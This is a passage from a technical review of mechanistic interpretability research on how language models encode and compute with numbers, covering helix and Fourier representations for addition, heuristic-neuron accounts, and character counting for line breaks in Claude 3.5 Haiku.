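A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so E_m has to be longer than E_q, and larger numbers need longer vectors. For a required margin between neighbouring numbers, the arrangement with the smallest total squared length puts every vector on one ray from the origin, Eᵢ = aᵢp, with aᵢ positive and increasing in i. The model can compare numbers on this ray but can't name them. The score for candidate j is aᵢ(p·Uⱼ), and since aᵢ is positive, the same candidate has the highest score for every i.

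Another dimension solves the problem, and the encoding doesn't have to bend. Take Eᵢ = (aᵢ, 1) and Uⱼ = (2aⱼ, −aⱼ²). These number vectors lie on a straight line that misses the origin, and the score for candidate j is

2aᵢaⱼ − aⱼ² = aᵢ² − (aᵢ − aⱼ)²

which is largest when j = i. The need to name numbers thus explains why the model uses more than the ray, but not why the trained vectors form a curve.

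In the trained model, the first principal component accounts for about 70% of the variance and rises almost steadily with the number. Hindupur, Fel and Ba call it the order component, and they call everything perpendicular to it, where the curve bends, the readout component. To test them separately, they replaced one component of a number's vector with that of a larger number. Suppose 300 is the largest number so far and the replacement comes from 500. If they replace the order component, the model should keep answering 300 even after 400 appears, because it now ranks 300 as if it were 500. If they replace the readout component, the model should answer 500 until 400 appears and then switch to 400.

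The results mostly fit this view. The order patch carried over the larger number's rank at 40% of the relevant positions and its name at under 1%. The 40% is low mainly because attention is spread too widely when the competing numbers are close. The readout patch carried over the name at 92% and the rank at under 3%. In a second test with a decoy number, the order patch made the decoy win in 87% of 1,000 cases. Patches along other directions had no effect, but they were also much smaller, so this control doesn't fully separate the effect of direction from that of size.

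The straight direction depends on how the model compares numbers. When the researchers replaced the dot product with a score based on distance, the first component's share of the variance fell to 2.7%, and the component no longer followed the order of the numbers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used a similar toy transformer that outputs the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Hindupur, Fel and Ba note that one direction for size also dominates that model's attention scores.

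The ridge probe mentioned earlier largely missed the order component, probably because it is fitted only to predict the number and so also uses the readout component to improve its predictions. A simpler method, subtracting the average vector for the smaller half of the numbers from the average for the larger half, gave a direction whose cosine with the order component was 0.99.

### Limits of the evidence

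The evidence for the full mechanism comes from one language model, one prompt format and two-digit numbers. In the patching tests, the numbers in each prompt differed by more than 10, so comparing the tens digits was always enough. The tests can't show whether the same direction decides between 57 and 58. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer. The model may reach the same answer in other ways, and distributed alignment search can find directions that work as shortcuts.

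Evidence from other models is more limited. Cacioli moved activations along a direction for number size in Llama 3 8B. At layer 5, this shifted the probability of the model's answer by about 2.8 percentage points, four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the ordering of numbers was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The layer 23 result is only weak evidence against the model using such a direction there, because the direction came from a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to only 26 numbers.

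A model can also answer a comparison wrongly even when a linear probe can read the correct result from its activations. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tested seven open models on pairs of numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear probe identified the larger number from the activations more than 93% of the time, but the models' answers were right only 50–70% of the time.

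Even when a task is about order, a model need not use a single direction for the quantity. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities is larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. If a model first converted both lengths to one scale, their positions on that scale should predict its preferences. For pairs within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, those positions explained under 4% of the variance in the preferences of Qwen3-4B-Base. Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. Intervening on the numeral and unit differences also steered the answers better than intervening on the converted lengths.

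The main objection is that most operations need more than order. Addition needs the exact numbers, which a compressed scale preserves poorly. On a logarithmic scale, 98 and 99 are only about a ninth as far apart as 10 and 11, so noise too small to confuse 60 with 10 could easily change the last digit of a sum. On a circle of period 10, neighbouring last digits are equally far apart whether the number is 11 or 99. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues accept this limit and confine their claim to ordered quantities that don't repeat in cycles. They say that addition and periodic concepts may use more of the curve.

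## The view that the model computes with the curve: addition on number helices

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) used GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, to test whether position along a straight line is precise enough for addition. A line fitted to the model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997, but the typical error was still about 1.6 per number, and a sum is correct only if the total error is below one half. When they added positions along the line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 were correct, while GPT-J gets over 80% of them right. They call this test preliminary, and a more precise line might exist. They propose that GPT-J and two similar models also place each number on several circles and add by moving around them.

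### Earlier work on circles

The idea comes from *modular addition*, in which sums wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues analyzed a small transformer they had trained to add numbers modulo a prime. The network was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs but eventually answered all the others correctly, as *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) recounts. It gave each number an angle on a circle and combined the angles of the two numbers being added. It did this on several circles at once, with a different step size on each. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that only the correct answer gets a high score on every circle. Zhong and colleagues later named the method the Clock algorithm.

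In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260 and found *Fourier features* in its activations, which are sines and cosines of a quantity at fixed periods. Ordinary addition doesn't obviously require such periodic structure, because it doesn't wrap around. Some parts of the model raised the scores of all answers close to the correct one, while others raised the scores of all answers that left the same remainder as the correct one when divided by a particular number, for example all even answers when the correct one was even.

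When Zhou and colleagues then filtered the slow waves out of the MLP outputs, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 36%, and wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100. When they instead filtered the fast waves out of the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78%, and wrong answers were off by less than 6. So the model used slow waves to get the approximate size of the answer and fast waves to get its last digit. The same architecture trained from scratch on sums developed no such features. Its accuracy was 94.4%, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

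The filtering is the important part of this evidence because periodic patterns are easy to find. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) detected peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Each of these numbers and each answer is a single token in all three models.

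They model the activation for a number a as

helix(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Each column of the matrix C is a direction in the residual stream, and each entry of B(a) gives the distance along one of those directions. With a single circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the curve with four circles and one shared straight component a *generalized helix*. The sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine functions contribute.

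The helix has periods of 2, 5 and 10 because the Fourier spectrum of GPT-J's activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 has peaks there. It also has a period of 100, partly because of another peak and partly because we count in tens. The peak at period 2 disappears when the analysis includes one more number, but later tests showed that the model uses this component. The helix also has a linear part because the first principal component of the activations rises almost linearly from 0 to 99. This component jumps at 100, so GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and the formula covers only numbers below 100.

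To find C, they recorded the residual stream at the token for a, reduced it to 100 dimensions with PCA, and used least squares to predict these 100 values from B(a). They then converted the result back to the full space. As with reverse R², the regression predicts the activation from the number.

Nine functions might fit almost any data, so the researchers checked for overfitting. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked for the other 20% in the patching tests described below. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect on the model's answers. They also fitted the period-100 circle without the numbers ending in 3, then projected those numbers onto it. The omitted numbers landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.

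### The Clock algorithm

On a circle of period T, the number a sits at the angle 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and whole turns drop out. For 27 + 45:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 45 | Total, less whole turns | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | the sum is even |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | remainder 2 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | last digit 2 |
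| 100 | 97.2° | 162° | 259.2° | 72 |

The model doesn't hold the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines. If α and β are the angles of the two numbers, two identities give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the period-10 circle, 27 has the coordinates (−0.309, −0.951) and 45 has (−1, 0). The angle-addition identities give (−0.309)(−1) − (−0.951)(0) = 0.309 for the cosine and (−0.951)(−1) + (−0.309)(0) = 0.951 for the sine. These are the coordinates of the angle 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of the sum 27 + 45 = 72. On the period-100 circle, the coordinates of 27 and 45 are (−0.125, 0.992) and (−0.951, 0.309). They combine to give (−0.187, −0.982), the position of 72.

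The period-100 circle gives the full answer without the other three, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of more than 1.8° would produce the wrong sum. On the period-10 circle, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the model can be off by almost 18° and still get the last digit right. Numbers that share a last digit are at least ten apart, which is also 36° on the period-100 circle. Together, the two circles tolerate errors ten times as large as the period-100 circle does alone.

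To see which mistakes this arrangement allows, suppose the model scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(2π(a + b − c)/T) over the four periods. The correct answer, 72, scores 4. The answer 73 scores only 1.12 because it is on the opposite side of the period-2 circle and well off on the period-5 and period-10 circles. But 62 and 82 both score 3.81 because they match the correct answer on every circle except the largest. GPT-J's errors follow this pattern. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

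A missed carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. They concluded that GPT-J makes these errors when it converts the helix of the sum into an answer. Its scores for the possible answers have a strong period of 10 and a slight slope in favour of smaller numbers, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common.

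The numbers 72 and 172 have the same position on all four circles, and sums in this task go up to 198. The straight component can separate the two. Many of GPT-J's late neurons also raise and lower the scores of answers with a period of 200, which may help separate them too.

### Four stages in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the computation through GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's. They describe four stages:

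1. GPT-J represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18, with some help from attention heads, turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, along with a few heads, read the new helix and raise the score of the correct answer.

Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Of those 20, eleven copy the helices of a and b, five (nearly all in layers 24–26) pass the helix of the sum to the output, and four do some of both.

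The boundary between the third and fourth stages is based on the MLP outputs. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix for a + b fits these outputs increasingly well, and they affect the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the helix fits them less well, and more of their effect on the answer's score is direct.

The neurons change at the same layer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only the most influential 1% of neurons (4,587) and held the rest at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. They then described the input to each of these neurons with a formula made of a, b, a + b and the cosines of each at the four periods. The terms in a and b dominate in layers 14–18, and the terms in a + b dominate in later layers. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with the formula's values preserved about 75% of their performance.

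### Evidence that the model uses the helix

In the main patching test, GPT-J reads a sum such as 61 + 45. The researchers replace the activation at 61 with the fitted helix's point for 27 and measure how much the model's score for 72 rises. For comparison, they patch in the real activation for 27, its first nine principal components, a fit that uses only the circles, and a polynomial fit that uses powers of the number up to the ninth. They repeat the test on five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the answer's score as a share of the rise from the real activation, with each version taken at the layer where it worked best.

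| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

The polynomial does badly on addition because it can change direction at most eight times, while each coordinate of the period-10 circle does so about 20 times between 0 and 99. Principal components probably also lose some of the short-period circles, since the helix's circles tend to get weaker as their periods get shorter.

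The circles do almost as well without the straight part, which counts against the idea that addition relies mainly on a single direction. The full model may still use the straight part, because the sine at period 100 overlaps with it and can partly replace it when it is removed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also removed the helix from the activation at a, which takes away at most nine of its 4,096 dimensions. Performance on addition fell about as much as it did when they removed the whole activation.

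"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" also fits helices for a, b and a + b at the last token, where the answer forms. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for a + b restored the answer better than 27 principal components did. The nine parameters count only the functions in B(a + b), and regression must also fit a direction for each. Because the fitted point is computed from the correct sum, the test shows only that later layers can read the answer in this form. The claim that GPT-J produces this form rests on the evidence from layers 14–18.

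The helix isn't a complete description of a number. It does worse than principal components on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Solving x − a = 0 only requires the model to repeat the number, so whatever the helix lacks there is unlikely to be a step in a calculation. It may be information about which token the model has read.

### How the angles combine

Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the operation that turns two helices into the helix of the sum. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities, but these require products such as cos α cos β, and a transformer's residual stream only adds.

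Another method starts by adding the two points as vectors. On the period-10 circle, the points for 27 and 45 add to (−1.309, −0.951), which points at 216°, halfway between their angles of 252° and 180°. Doubling 216° gives 432°, or 72° after a full turn, which is the correct angle for 27 + 45. The method fails when the two points are opposite each other, as they are for 27 and 42, because they cancel out. A network has to use other circles for that sum. Zhong and colleagues named this method the Pizza algorithm and reported that some small transformers use it instead of the Clock.

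In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that division. They studied small networks that add modulo 59, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In that network, too, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the flat disc that comes from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in such networks.

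Both methods can produce the same helix for a + b, so the patching results in GPT-J don't distinguish between them. The evidence supports the claim that GPT-J computes the helix of the sum from the helices of the two numbers, but doesn't establish that it does this by multiplying sines and cosines.

Support for the Clock is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B. The helix describes its input numbers well, but the helix for a + b affects the model's answers less than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are *gated*, meaning that each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream.

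### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides research on arithmetic in language models into two camps, one that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristic pattern matching. The main work in the second camp is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 300.

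Nikankin and colleagues also found that a few attention heads copy the inputs to the last token and that MLPs then produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. They plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of inputs and found patterns that people can describe. For example, one neuron is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

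They sorted such patterns into types. A neuron may respond when the two inputs are equal, or when an input or the result falls within a range, has a certain remainder after division, or matches a digit pattern such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units. They assigned a neuron to a type if the type's rule predicted at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. In their account, each heuristic adds a little to the correct answer's score, and many unrelated heuristics together make that score the highest. They call this a "bag of heuristics" and consider it neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation.

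They tested the account by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type reduced accuracy on the prompts to which that heuristic applies by 29% on average, from a starting point of 95%, and reduced it less on other prompts. They then chose neurons for each prompt, using only its inputs and correct answer to decide which heuristics should apply. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from heuristics that didn't apply.

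Pythia-6.9B seems to use the same mechanism through most of its training. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of the model from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to the final step, 143,000. In each one, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier algorithm.

Nikankin and colleagues' account of the model's errors is less clear. They expected wrong answers where too few heuristics applied, but the prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. On the wrong prompts, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. The heuristic types are also broad, and a neuron can belong to several. The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types by what people can recognise.

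### Whether the two accounts are compatible

The accounts overlap heavily in how they describe single neurons. A neuron whose input follows a cosine of a + b with period 10 is most active for sums with a certain last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a digit pattern. A neuron with period 100 or 200 is active over a broad stretch of sums, which makes it a range heuristic. The removal experiments can't separate the accounts either, because removing the Clock neurons that favour sums ending in 2 should make the model do worse on exactly those sums.

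The main disagreement is whether the neurons work together in an organised way. Nikankin and colleagues see a collection of unrelated rules and regard Fourier features as only part of the picture. In GPT-J, nine functions of the sum come close to capturing most of what later layers need. There would be no reason to expect this if the rules were unrelated, so it favours an organised computation in that model. But rules for equal inputs and specific three-digit patterns don't reduce to a few cosines, and the formula for GPT-J's neurons leaves about a quarter of their performance unexplained.

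The most direct evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which the case for the Clock had looked weakest. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) searched layer 18 for neurons that write into the part of the residual stream that holds the answer, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, mostly through errors on sums of two large numbers.

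Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and writes to a circle of the same period. The contributions of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the correct position on their circle. For example, one of the two period-2 neurons is active when an even and an odd number are added, giving an odd sum. Taken alone, this neuron is a clear example of a heuristic. When Feucht and colleagues removed both period-2 neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to the numbers next to it, as one would expect if the period-2 circle no longer separated odd from even.

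So the accounts are compatible in this layer, because single neurons follow simple rules that together add numbers on circles. The model also uses the same neurons to count forward through months and weekdays. The gated MLPs may supply the missing products. In these calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one factor that responds to one input and a second that responds to the other, and they multiply the two factors. But in plain addition both factors respond to both numbers, so the identities don't appear cleanly. The circles may not be the whole mechanism, because Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge them about tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably.

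The results so far concern numbers that fit into one token. Models that read one digit at a time must also handle carries. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied these in Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from the left, so each digit depends on a carry from columns it has not yet written. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. In the last layer, the activations form ten clusters, one for each output digit, with separate strands inside each cluster for carries of 0, 1 and 2. Points shift gradually along these strands as the contribution from the right grows. When the model gets a digit wrong, it is mostly off by one, and the activation lies between clusters. Wen and colleagues attribute these errors to noise in the model's estimate of the contribution, which pushes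 the estimate across a whole number and changes the carry.

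## Counting characters to break lines

Unlike the numbers in an addition problem, some quantities in a document are not written in the text, such as how many characters the current line already holds. Emails, source code and court rulings often keep every line within a fixed width, so a model that continues such text has to predict the line breaks as well as the words. The model can't see when a line is nearly full, as a person can, because it receives only token numbers, which don't indicate how many characters each token contains. In work that Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem.

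### The task

The paper's main example is a passage whose lines hold at most 50 characters. The current line has reached "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct next token is a newline, the character that ends a line. If the text gives the atomic number as 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to only 46 characters, so the model should continue on the same line.

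To get both cases right, the model has to count the characters on the line, infer the line width, subtract one from the other, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. The prompt doesn't state the width. Each earlier line only sets limits on it, because the words on that line fit and the next word didn't.

To test Haiku systematically, Gurnee and colleagues removed all the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, breaking each line at the last word boundary that fit. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. The *character count* at a token is the number of characters since the last newline, including the token's own.

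### What the linear probe finds

The linear probe mentioned earlier, with an R² of 0.985, reads the character count from the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0). If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, their standard deviation is

√((150² − 1)/12) ≈ 43.3

and the probe's typical error is

43.3 × √(1 − 0.985) ≈ 5.3 characters

An error of five characters in either direction is enough to get the example wrong. At a count of 42, the line has eight characters left. A reading of 47 would leave three, too few for "tin" and its space, and a reading of 37 would leave 13, enough for "aluminum".

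Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate weighted sum for each of the 150 counts. This classifier can follow a curve, but its typical error was also 5, so using a straight probe on a curved encoding doesn't fully explain the error, which they attribute to noise in the model's own estimate at that layer.

When the researchers' early probing failed, they didn't yet know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately, or that the width appears only at newline tokens. Some of their probes had targeted a mixture of the current position and the line width.

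The researchers made progress with a learned dictionary of features and an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how features raise or lower each other's activity on a given prompt. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines. The researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on the synthetic text, where the character count and line width were known at every token.

### Ten features along one curve

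The dictionary's 10 million features came from a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but covers several layers at once. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each feature's activity at each character count and found ten features whose activity varies smoothly with the count. Each is active over one stretch of the line, and the stretches overlap, so about two features are active at most counts. At the word "called" in the example, one of the active features covers counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another roughly 45 to 65.

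The stretches get wider as the count grows, so the model distinguishes small counts more finely than large ones. The researchers compare the features to place cells, mammalian neurons that each fire when the animal is in a particular place.

They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count, which gave 150 points, and applied PCA. Six components explain 95% of the variance. In the first three components the points look like a helix, and in the next three they follow a more complicated twist.

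The features and the curve describe the same encoding. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the 150 points from the ten features alone, the result stayed close to the original curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. A count between two features appears as a mixture of both. The researchers prefer to use the curve where they can find one, because otherwise they would have to track how every count feature interacts with every line-width feature.

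The division into ten stretches doesn't seem to be an accident of one dictionary, since dictionaries of other sizes produced features with very similar stretches. Some features did split further, with three all covering counts of about 20 to 45, but one responds at every line width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly when the line is nearly full. This report later discusses whether sparse autoencoders capture curves this neatly in general.

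### Why the curve ripples

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close. As the gap between them grows, the similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern *ringing*, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in signal processing. They found it in the average activations, the weights of the 150-way classifier, and the directions of the ten features.

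They attribute this to packing many points into few dimensions. Ideally, to keep counts distinct, each count's vector would be similar to those of nearby counts and perpendicular to all the others. This is easy to arrange in 150 dimensions, but in six dimensions at most six vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so most pairs of distant counts must have some similarity, positive or negative.

A toy model shows why the similarity oscillates. It places 150 points around a circle, so that the last is next to the first, and makes the ideal similarity depend only on the number of steps d between two points. A sum of cosines can express any similarity of this kind:

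s(d) = a₀ + a₁cos(2πd/150) + a₂cos(4πd/150) + …

A narrow peak needs many cosines. Each one uses two dimensions, for a cosine and a sine coordinate, and the constant uses one. With only five dimensions, the best approximation to a narrow peak keeps the constant and the two slowest cosines. If the peak is very narrow, their weights are nearly equal, and after scaling the result is approximately

s(d) = (1 + 2cos(2πd/150) + 2cos(4πd/150))/5

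| Steps apart | 0 | 15 | 30 | 44 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The peak is now wide, and the similarity swings below zero and back because the faster cosines that would have cancelled the swing are missing. Plotted in three dimensions, the points form a rippled loop. The two remaining cosines are also Fourier features, with periods of 150 and 75, so the curve is closely related to the number helix. Neighbouring counts stay similar because the curve lacks the helix's short periods.

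Gurnee and colleagues also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings of raised similarity. The curve bent more when the attraction covered fewer neighbours or the space had more dimensions. In three dimensions, it looked like the seam of a baseball. Haiku's encodings of row and column numbers in large tables have a similar shape and also show rings of raised similarity.

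Both models show that packing is enough to produce ringing, but not that training arrived at the curve this way. The ripples are also optimal only for the ideal similarity that the researchers chose, and another explanation derives such ripples from the statistics of text. One observation does fit the packing account well. From layer 0 to layer 3, the central peak in Haiku's similarities gets narrower while the secondary rings get higher, as we would expect if a sharper ideal peak were packed into the same small space.

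### Building the count from token lengths

Haiku's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, encode each token's length in characters. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a character count. Gurnee and colleagues leave the MLPs out of their analysis because the heads affect the representation of the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

It isn't obvious how attention could count at all. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions, with weights that add up to 1, so it doesn't automatically grow as a line gets longer. The newline provides a way around this. Suppose a head gives each token since the last newline a weight of 0.05 and gives the newline whatever is left. If the newline contributes nothing, and every other token contributes its length times a fixed vector p, the output after 42 characters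 is

0.05 × 42 × p = 2.1p

The output moves along a ray in proportion to the count. With these weights, the method works for up to 20 tokens, at which point the attention on the newline reaches zero.

Haiku's heads use the newline in this way, but different heads cover different parts of the line. One head in layer 0 attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens, where it raises the evidence for counts of 5 to 20 and lowers it for counts of 30 to 80. Further along the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output defaults to a count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters each. Tokens shorter than four characters then shift the evidence towards smaller counts, and tokens of five or more characters shift it towards larger ones. When the head attends partly to the newline and partly to other tokens, its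 output blends these responses.

Other heads make the switch at different distances from the newline. Each head in layer 0 writes along a nearly straight ray, but the rays point in different directions and the heads contribute at different stages of the line, so their sum traces a curve. Estimates from the five main heads in layer 0 have an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. If the counts are evenly spread, the typical error falls from about 11 characters to about 7.5. The heads in layer 1 also use token lengths, and they refine the rough count from layer 0.

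### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline token, Haiku stores the number of characters in the line that just ended. A partly different set of heads computes this count. Gurnee and colleagues didn't determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. It might take the longest, or average the most recent ones.

The character count is at the current token and the line width is at an earlier newline, so an attention head has to combine them. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to make a *query* and each earlier token's vector by another to make a *key*. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more the head attends to that key's token.

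Gurnee and colleagues found heads, which they call *boundary heads*, whose matrices line up the two curves. In the residual stream, the probe vectors for the count and the width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but their cosine similarity is still only about 0.25. Multiplying the vectors by a boundary head's matrices raises the peak similarity to almost 1, and the best match for each width is then a slightly smaller count. A random head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

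A single circle is enough to show how this works. Put the count i at the angle ωi and the width k at the angle ωk, where ω is the angle for one character. If the head's matrices rotate every count forward by ε characters, the dot product of query and key is

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The head attends most strongly to the newline when k − i, the number of characters left in the line, equals ε. With ε = 5, attention peaks when five characters remain, so the same rule works whether the line is 50 or 120 characters wide.

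The actual curve bends through six dimensions, and a linear map can slide only some such curves along themselves. The toy model made of cosines has this property, because rotating each of its circles by the right angle moves every point by one step. The curves from the particle simulation generally don't. Haiku's curve has it at least approximately, and Fourier components explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. So packing alone doesn't explain the curve's most useful property.

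Ringing also appears in the attention scores, where it creates weaker matches at the wrong distances. It does little harm because attention applies an exponential function to the scores, which gives much more weight to the highest ones.

One boundary head can't report the distance precisely. What it reads from the newline is roughly a fixed vector multiplied by the amount of attention, so its output moves along a line, forward as attention grows and back as it fades. One of the heads, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku therefore uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset:

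| Head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

The three outputs add up to a curve on which the values from 0 to 20 are evenly spaced. Two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the model's representation of characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues report that after finding one boundary head, they correctly predicted that there must be others.

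### Why one dimension would not be enough

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why representing the character count as a single number along a line would not work. One is that the model couldn't rotate it. If the count and the width each had only one coordinate, an attention head could do little more than multiply them. A line with 42 characters and a width of 50 would score 42 × 50 = 2,100. A line with 40 characters and a width of 60 would score higher, at 2,400, even though it has 20 characters left instead of eight. For any width, the score would keep rising with the count instead of peaking at a chosen distance from the end.

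This rules out a single coordinate, but it doesn't prove that the encoding must curve. A straight line that misses the origin gives every number the same nonzero second coordinate, here 1. From the count (i, 1) and the width (k, 1), a head could make the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k), whose dot product is i − k. At any width, that score rises steadily as the line of text fills up. It would encode how much room is left, though it wouldn't produce several heads that peak at different distances, which Haiku has.

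Their other reason for bending, resolution, is stronger. The vectors for 41 and 42 have to be some minimum distance apart to remain distinguishable despite noise. If the counts lie at that spacing along a ray from the origin, the vector for 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale each vector before a layer uses it, so only differences in direction remain. A straight line that misses the origin spans less than 180° as seen from the origin, so 150 counts along it would be at most about 1.2° apart on average. A curve that winds through six dimensions can be much longer while every point on it stays about the same distance from the origin.

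The resolution argument also predicts that a quantity with a smaller range needs fewer dimensions. This holds for the number of characters remaining. The researchers studied it only for values below 40, and it needed two dimensions instead of six.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, features respond to the approaching end of the line regardless of which word comes next. Later features combine the space left with the length of the most likely next token. Some of these are active only if that token is too long and raise the newline's score, while others are active when it just fits and lower the score. In the "aluminum" example, the most influential feature in the attribution graph signals that a word is too long for the line. Its two main inputs are a feature for the approaching end of the line and one for the word "aluminum".

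To see how the model combines the two lengths, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations at about 90% of the model's depth, for 1 to 15 characters remaining and for next tokens of 1 to 15 characters. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. If we treat each as a straight direction, the activation contains

x = r·i + l·j

where i is the number of characters remaining, j is the length of the next token including its space, and r and l are the two directions. A single weighted sum can then return j − i. It gives 9 − 8 = 1 for "aluminum" and 4 − 8 = −4 for "tin", so a flat boundary at zero separates the cases that need a newline from those that don't.

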